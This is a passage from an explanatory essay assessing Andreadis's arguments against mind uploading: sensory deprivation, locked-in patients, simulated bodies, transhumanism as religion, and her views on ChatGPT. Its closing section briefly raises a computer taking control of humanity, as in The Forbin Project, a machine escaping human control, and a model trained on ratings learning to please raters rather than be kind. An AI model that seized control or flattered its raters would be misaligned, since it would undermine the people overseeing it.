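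Research on sensory deprivation supports her better. The Conversation's *Silicon soul* discusses an upload whose sensory neurons stay silent, and describes experiments from the 1950s by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb paid students to lie down around the clock in glasses, helmets and gloves that shut out most sensation. Many began to hallucinate. A healthy waking brain needs varied signals and can malfunction within days without them. The students' bodies were intact, so the experiments cannot show whether the signals have to come from a biological body.

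### People who cannot move or feel

Andreadis wrote that being imprisoned inside one's head was "a recipe for insanity". People with locked-in syndrome come closest to that condition. Damage to the brainstem leaves them conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only with their eyes. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 of them, in which 72 per cent said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, 58 per cent did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, and 7 per cent wished for euthanasia.

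Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients over six years. Nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved, and how disabled they were at the start did not predict how they felt at the end. Relatives and carers tend to assume that such patients are worse off than the patients themselves report, according to Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*. The most miserable patients may not have answered the surveys. Even so, many people have lost nearly all movement and stayed sane, though they have usually kept sensation and can still see, hear, and feel hunger, warmth and pain.

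A complete spinal cord injury also cuts off sensation from below the damage, and here the findings support Andreadis a little more. Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 30 patients with 16 healthy people and found that the patients felt more detached from their bodies. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss an experiment in which patients recognised emotional faces as well as other people did but had trouble judging their own feelings about frightening and angry scenes. So bodily signals seem to contribute to emotion. These losses are far milder than madness, but the patients still have a face, a beating heart and a brain that developed in a whole body.

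In 2013, Andreadis discussed brain tissue that had never had a body, in Scientific American's *Floating Brains and Invasive Minds*. Madeline Lancaster and colleagues had grown stem cells into "organoids", small balls of tissue that resembled the early human cortex, with layers of cells and bursts of electrical activity. Andreadis admired the work and expected it to help explain brain disease. But she thought organoids would almost certainly never become full working brains, even with scaffolding and a substitute for blood, because they lacked the surroundings in which a brain normally forms. She told a reader of her blog that she was curious to see which parts of those surroundings were indispensable.

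People had excitedly called the other study in the article a "Vulcan mind meld". Rajesh Rao and Andrea Stocco had used a signal from one person's scalp to trigger a magnetic pulse over another's head, which made the second person's hand twitch and press a space bar. Andreadis compared this to making a frog's leg jump with an electric current. She concluded that organoid research would lead to "better maintained brains in carbon bodies" rather than "masterminds in silicon jars". The organoids support her view that a brain needs a body to develop, but an upload would copy a brain that had already developed in one.

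### Empathy, and a story about a dog

Andreadis warned that people who left their bodies might lose their empathy and become "at best idiot savants, at worst psychotic killers". She said a short story showed this.

The main characters of *The People of Sand And Slag* (Bacigalupi, 2004) have bodies. They are three guards at a mine in a poisoned future Montana who eat sand and mining waste and regrow any limb they lose. They swim, get tattoos, have sex on the beach and implant razor blades in their skin for decoration. One day they find a living dog, which astonishes them because it can be hurt and takes weeks to heal. They keep it for a while, and it learns to shake hands and sleeps beside the narrator, Chen. Then it gets tangled in wire, nobody wants to keep paying for its food, and they roast it. Chen thinks it tastes "okay", but he sometimes misses it afterwards.

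If the guards have lost their compassion, they lost it by becoming invulnerable and no longer needing other living things. This fits Andreadis's statement that people might lose empathy "without context" reasonably well, though a story can only illustrate a prediction. The story doesn't fit uploading, because the guards owe their toughness to altered genes and tiny worms in their bellies, which is much closer to the biological enhancement she favoured than to life in a computer.

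Researchers have looked for the effect in people with spinal cord injuries, with mixed results. Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, gave an empathy questionnaire to 15 patients and 15 healthy people. The patients averaged 55 points and the healthy people 68. But the patients whose chronic pain was most unpleasant showed the least concern for others, so the pain itself may have reduced their sympathy. Guadagni and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, found that patients scored higher than healthy people at taking another person's perspective. The researchers suggested that the patients were using reasoning to work out what they could no longer easily feel.

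Something similar may happen in people who have never felt pain because of a rare inherited condition. When they watch someone else get hurt, the brain regions involved in empathy still respond, according to *Walking a fine line*. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* adds that they also use parts of the frontal lobes, perhaps to infer the other person's feelings. Some evidence does support Andreadis's view. *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion* cites a finding that people who sense their own bodily signals well are also more sensitive to other people's emotions. The body seems to help with empathy, but people who lose some of its signals, or never had them, can often understand others' feelings in another way.

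### Could a simulated body do the job?

The obvious reply is to give the upload a simulated body. Cold Takes, a blog about the long-term future, describes a digital copy of a person exchanging signals with a virtual body in a virtual world. When the copy decides to move its hand, the virtual hand moves and sends back the right sensations. If the signals match those from a living body, the copied brain gets its pingbacks and should not flail.

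SelfAwarePatterns' *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible* (2017) proposes adapting the copy as well. Engineers might replace the lower levels of sensory processing to suit a new body's sensors and leave the rest of the mind alone. The blogger says that most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and that people with severe damage there are clumsy but seem mentally complete. That oversimplifies, since neurologists have also linked cerebellar damage to problems with planning, language and mood.

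Andreadis anticipated the objection that the entire universe could be recreated in virtual reality. She replied that "at that point, we're in god territory", and that somebody might still unplug the computer or delete its inhabitants. Neither answer refutes the objection. The simulation would need to supply only what one person can sense at a time, which is still enormously difficult but much less than a universe. People with living bodies can be killed too. If a simulated body would keep the mind sane until someone pulled the plug, her argument is no longer about whether a mind can function without a living body, but about how hard it would be to build a simulated one.

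The neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception, agrees with Andreadis in *Uploading the human mind to a computer* (2025) that an upload could not live in "a pure mental bubble". It would need to see, hear, touch, blink, sense its heart rate, keep a daily rhythm and do thousands of other things. He points out that many people regard sensory deprivation as torture, and warns that even minor distortions in the simulation could do serious mental harm. Researchers lack both the computing power and the knowledge to build such a simulation. Rahnev still fully expects uploading to happen. He would be shocked to see it within 100 years, but thinks it might come in 200.

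Rahnev may be too strict about minor distortions, since people adjust to new glasses, hearing aids and artificial limbs. But doctors cannot yet reliably treat phantom pain with false signals, even when only one arm is missing, which gives some idea of how hard the larger task would be. In mirror therapy, a patient watches the reflection of the good arm moving where the missing one should be. *The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees* reports that the pain fell in one such study. However, the review of motor imagery treatments mentioned above cites an assessment of six therapies, including mirrors and virtual reality, that found none better than the control treatment.

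### A different kind of body

In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, the historian Michael Bess asks why anyone would go to the trouble of simulating an ordinary human body if the result is just another humanlike person. He allows that the new body might be tougher and that its owner could keep a spare, but most transhumanists want far more than that. In a passage quoted in an essay on The Anarchist Library, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who favoured uploading, predicted that a human mind in cyberspace would "lumber about in a massively inappropriate body simulation", like a diver in a heavy suit, while artificial intelligences sped past.

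Vita-More saw no reason to confine a person to a single bodily form, biological or otherwise, and asked, "Why limit our choices?" She said many people already spent part of their lives as avatars in virtual worlds, and she thought it very likely that they would one day live in several bodies and places at once. In 2009, however, an avatar was an image on a screen, controlled by a person with a living body.

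Andreadis and Vita-More agreed that humans would struggle in non-biological bodies. In the comments under Vita-More's article, Andreadis wrote that humans "as we have evolved" would be unable to thrive, or even function well, if they moved to a silicon frame. (She also complained that Vita-More had misreported her views on artificial minds.) Vita-More replied that humans would find "enormous difficulty in non-biological bodies", which was why transhumanists intended such bodies for transhuman and posthuman beings. Andreadis asked whether those beings would include the descendants of humans, because otherwise people would be helping to bring about their own extinction. Vita-More said that of course the transhuman evolves from the human. She did not explain how anyone would get through the stages in between, where Andreadis expected the trouble.

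Some other commenters were more concerned about their own bodies aging. One still enjoyed having a body, though less than when young, and expected to enjoy it much less or not at all in 30 years. This reader would "jump on" the offer of a robotic or virtual body then, however hard it was to get used to, because it "beats being in a wheelchair, confined to bed, or dead". Another wanted to enjoy bodily pleasures indefinitely and doubted that the body would last, but did not want to be immortal as a brain in a jar without the freedom and "sensory richness" of the present body. The first reader expected artificial bodies to offer more sensation and pleasure than living ones.

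## What does she say about the Singularity and about machine minds?

Andreadis often described transhumanists in religious terms. In "If I Can't Dance", on Astrogator's Logs, she called the people who prophesy the Singularity "neo-Rupturists", apparently a pun on the Rapture, when some Protestants expect Christ to lift believers into heaven. She wrote that they could hardly wait for bodies that would never lose their memory or their erections. She also called transhumanists "techno-monks", accusing them of self-denial. This fits a little oddly with their hope for better bodies, though monks also expected a reward later.

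She also called the idea that intelligence can and must be augmented a "transhumanist article of faith". In June 2009, in the comments under Vita-More's reply to her, she wrote more soberly that transhumanism had many flavours but that "the rupturist/millennarian strain is strong in it". Millenarians expect a sudden and total change in the world, usually soon. The label fits many singularitarians, but it doesn't suit transhumanists who want more modest improvements, such as better hearing aids.

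Her harshest comparison was with Heaven's Gate, a cult whose 39 members killed themselves in California in 1997, expecting to leave their bodies for a spacecraft behind a comet. Andreadis said transhumanism would be comparable if the beings it hoped for were not descended from humans, though Vita-More assured her that they would be. Another commenter objected to her talk of extinction and asked whether *Homo habilis* parents should have killed any infant who looked too much like *Homo sapiens*. He thought they would have been proud of such a child. His example works for change by descent but not for uploading, in which Andreadis thought a person would die in a scanner and leave a copy.

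Vita-More found the comparison with the cult bizarre. She said that Heaven's Gate had dealt in a myth of salvation while transhumanists dealt with science, and she wondered whether the cult's members had been dancing as much as they should. When a commenter called Stephen described transhumanism as "a secularized Christian theology", she replied that it was a philosophical outlook based on "science, technology and reason", and that critical thinking was essential to it. She was less convincing about the article of faith. She wrote that transhumanists supported augmenting intelligence "as a fact", but whether people must become cleverer is not a question of fact.

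### Does the likeness to religion matter?

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers expected God to soon defeat evil and establish a new kingdom, where people would live forever in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected technology to soon end forgetfulness and death, so that people could live forever in cyberspace as software. They also expected the dead to return, as simulations good enough to count as the originals. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, found that both stories have an earthly paradise followed by a second stage. Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed, and machines turn Earth into a paradise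 before they supersede biological life.

Andreadis used the likeness to religion to tease people, while Geraci used it to explain why the ideas had spread so widely and why Google had helped to fund Kurzweil's Singularity University. He thought the promises were important "whether or not they are plausible". He classed transhumanism as a religious movement because it offers its members transcendence, meaning and a community. Vita-More was talking about how transhumanists reach their beliefs, so she and Geraci could both be right. Geraci's definition of religion is also so broad that it would include a good deal of philosophy, since it covers any attempt to work out what being human means in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman.

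Geraci argued that Western culture had shaped these hopes, and contrasted it with Japan. When industrial robots were new there, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals to welcome them into factories, and workers brought the robots flowers. This suggests that a country's religion affects how its people receive robots. It is weaker evidence about the origin of the wish to upload, since people who have never read the Book of Revelation also want to avoid death. Scholars still draw the comparison, and Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, called the promise of a mind freed from its mortal body a "dream" that Moravec, Kurzweil and their successors share.

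A belief can have religious roots and still be true. Alchemists wanted to make gold for partly mystical reasons, and physicists have since made it from other metals, though in minute amounts and at great cost. Likewise, a person's motives for holding a belief don't settle whether it is true. In October 2009 Andreadis told a reader of Astrogator's Logs that she liked the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had said that Kurzweil was terrified of death and that this distorted his vision. Fear may have distorted Kurzweil's vision, which is a good reason to check his evidence carefully, but he could still be right about computers.

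Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the Singularity. According to Geraci, most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but nearly all thought this was at least centuries away. That estimate already looks much too long for many kinds of intellectual work.

### Androids, aliens and minds without carbon

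Andreadis was less dismissive of artificial minds than of uploading. Kirkus Reviews reported that her 1998 book on *Star Trek* used the show's machine intelligences, from the android Data to sentient computer viruses, to explain biology. She allowed that life on some distant planet might be based on silicon instead of carbon. Such creatures would still be subject to gravity and electromagnetism and would need sense organs and some kind of genetic code.

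She also complained that *Star Trek*'s aliens were too much like people. Techgnosis' *Physicists on Star Trek* (1998), a review of several books on the science of the series, gives some of her examples. Different species interbreed with unlikely ease, and even a crystal that eats planets behaves like a mammal. The writers seemed uneasy about anything that threatened individual independence, so they made villains of the Changelings, a collective species, and of the Borg, who are part flesh and part machine.

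The philosopher Richard Hanley devoted almost half of another book in the review to whether Data is a person. He concluded that Data is, arguing that a mind is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Andreadis's later comments suggest she might have agreed about Data, while denying that a human could ever move into Data's body.

She gave a forecast in her book's epilogue, which she reposted on Astrogator's Logs in 2009, "very lightly updated", as *Forever Young*. She considered human immortality and the transporter unlikely, if not impossible, but expected intelligent robots, "quite possibly in the near future". She also guessed that a thirst for knowledge might be the one characteristic common to all intelligent life.

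Vita-More misunderstood Andreadis on this point, writing that she believed "the carbon body is essential to be empathic and loving". Andreadis replied that this conflated two issues. She had repeatedly said that people might be able to create other minds and that these "need not be carbon-based". She added that a sufficiently complex artificial intelligence would start to feel emotions as soon as it was conscious. Her warning about silicon bodies concerned only humans. Vita-More answered that she had meant the general thrust of the essay, but Andreadis was right about what her own essay said. In "If I Can't Dance", she wrote that "we" might lose our empathy by uploading.

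Andreadis offered no evidence that a conscious machine would have emotions. She may have been reasoning from people, who need emotions to make decisions. But a chess program chooses its moves apparently without caring who wins, so decisions do not always require feeling. It is also not obvious that a machine that could see colours would have to be capable of sadness.

A few months later a reader asked what she thought of creating a conscious intelligence far superior to humans. She answered that artificial intelligence was "far likelier than uploading", but she reserved judgment on whether it would be superior. She asked how anyone would define "superior", and said that humans, as the creators, would need time and effort to fine-tune the AI. The reader suggested faster and larger thoughts, a wider awareness and a life not confined to one planet. Andreadis found this interesting, but said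 that at some point the distinction between gods and such "artilects" (artificial intellects) becomes blurry.

Her point about fine-tuning does not answer the argument for the Singularity. Singularitarians agree that humans will have to build the first very intelligent machine. They expect the machine to take over improving itself after that, and she did not explain why it couldn't.

### Her 2023 essay on ChatGPT

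Andreadis returned to the subject on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her essay on Astrogator's Logs, "Humanity: Eloi and Morlocks", takes its title from H.G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, in which humanity has split into the idle, childlike Eloi and the Morlocks, who tend machines underground. She compared the output of ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to "frothy millefeuilles" that look human only on the top layer. She wrote that both programs "spectacularly" lacked context and could not integrate concepts. ChatGPT had produced a long essay praising churros as precision surgical tools, and she thought errors like this could end with aeroplanes falling out of the sky.

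This described the chatbots of early 2023 reasonably well, but it is badly out of date. By late 2026 AI models had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which requires integrating concepts. They also often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which a program that kept losing the context could not do.

Models still sometimes produce confident falsehoods. Andreadis noticed that people do too, and recalled physicists who had lectured her on arsenic-based DNA. She also called the emergence of intelligent AI "still wishful thinking". That is out of date if she meant the ability to solve hard problems, but if she meant consciousness, a mathematical proof does not settle whether AI has it.

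Most of the essay's complaints are about society, and better software does not resolve them. She wrote that the "core question" would remain after engineers had debugged both programs. Her first complaint was that the companies had trained them on enormous numbers of artists' works without asking, paying or offering a way to opt out. Correcting how a program draws hands does not change that. She admitted that the programs could be extremely useful to artists at the start of a project, and that many people had once resisted digital art too.

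She expected writing and illustration to survive, but as hobbies for people with time and money. Companies would bypass artists, whose incomes were already "abysmal". Other fields would lose skill too, as organisations replaced expert judgment with rigid scripts and cut the spare capacity that catches mistakes. Her example was ordinary people who had begun to manage their own investments. She said most of them made colossal errors, but gave no figures. Her worry about incomes becomes more serious as programs improve, because companies then have more reason to use them in place of illustrators.

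She also objected that users could only rent such programs, at a price the owner could raise at will. That wasn't true of all of them even then, since in August 2022 Stability AI had released an image generator, Stable Diffusion, that anyone could download.

The choice of jobs to automate annoyed her most. She wanted robots that could wash dishes without smashing them, but instead people were delivering groceries while computers made pictures. She thought NASA's rovers proved that engineers could build capable helpers if society had the will. But driving a rover slowly over empty ground, with a large team supervising, is very different from handling wet glasses in a crowded kitchen. Companies automated writing and drawing first partly because the internet holds billions of examples of both, but no comparable record of how a wet glass feels in the hand.

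She ends the essay by predicting that truly intelligent AI may emerge at some point but "will not resemble us in the slightest", because a human brain is nothing like a computer. That is a reason to expect a different mechanism, but different mechanisms can produce similar behavior. Language models, for example, learn from human writing and pick up human arguments, jokes and prejudices. Her prediction is also in tension with her earlier views that every intelligent being is curious and every conscious machine has emotions, since an AI with those traits would resemble us at least slightly.

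### Did she think AI was dangerous?

Andreadis said very little about whether machine minds would be dangerous. In May 2009 a reader complained that people always assumed artificial minds would wipe them out, when a truly intelligent machine would probably leave Earth to explore. She replied with the example of *Blade Runner*, whose artificial humans foolishly return to Earth, and observed that "even smart humans often make stupid choices". The same reader later described *The Forbin Project*, a film in which a computer takes control of humanity without malice, by following its makers' orders. Many AI safety researchers fear something close to this, but Andreadis did not discuss the idea.

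Her most direct statement is an August 2012 comment under her reprint of "Ghost in the Shell" on Astrogator's Logs. A reader had linked to an article about the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's falling-out with the transhumanists. She called the dispute largely irrelevant, like arguing over the fine points of Ptolemy's astronomy. She wrote that any artificial intelligence that did arise would be completely different from humans, and that "it won't have 'niceness' inbuilt because it cannot be quantified".

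On this point she was closer to Yudkowsky than her jokes about singularitarians suggest, because he also thought that nobody could take a machine's kindness for granted. Her reason is less persuasive, because developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers without defining niceness. But the model may learn to please the raters rather than to be kind.

In 2023 she warned of harm from AI, including fraud, dangerous errors and a loss of skills and independence that "bodes ill" for the survival of the species. These harms all come from people using the technology badly or depending on it too much. She did not say whether a machine might escape human control, how likely that was or what anyone should do about it.

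Her case against uploading does not address this danger either. Even if no mind can leave its brain, engineers could build a separate machine mind, which could do great damage whether or not it was conscious. If anything, her argument makes the prospect worse for transhumanists. As Geraci and Robinson explain, Moravec and Kurzweil thought humans could match superintelligent machines only by merging with them and eventually replacing their own bodies with machine ones. If Andreadis is right, people cannot keep up that way.
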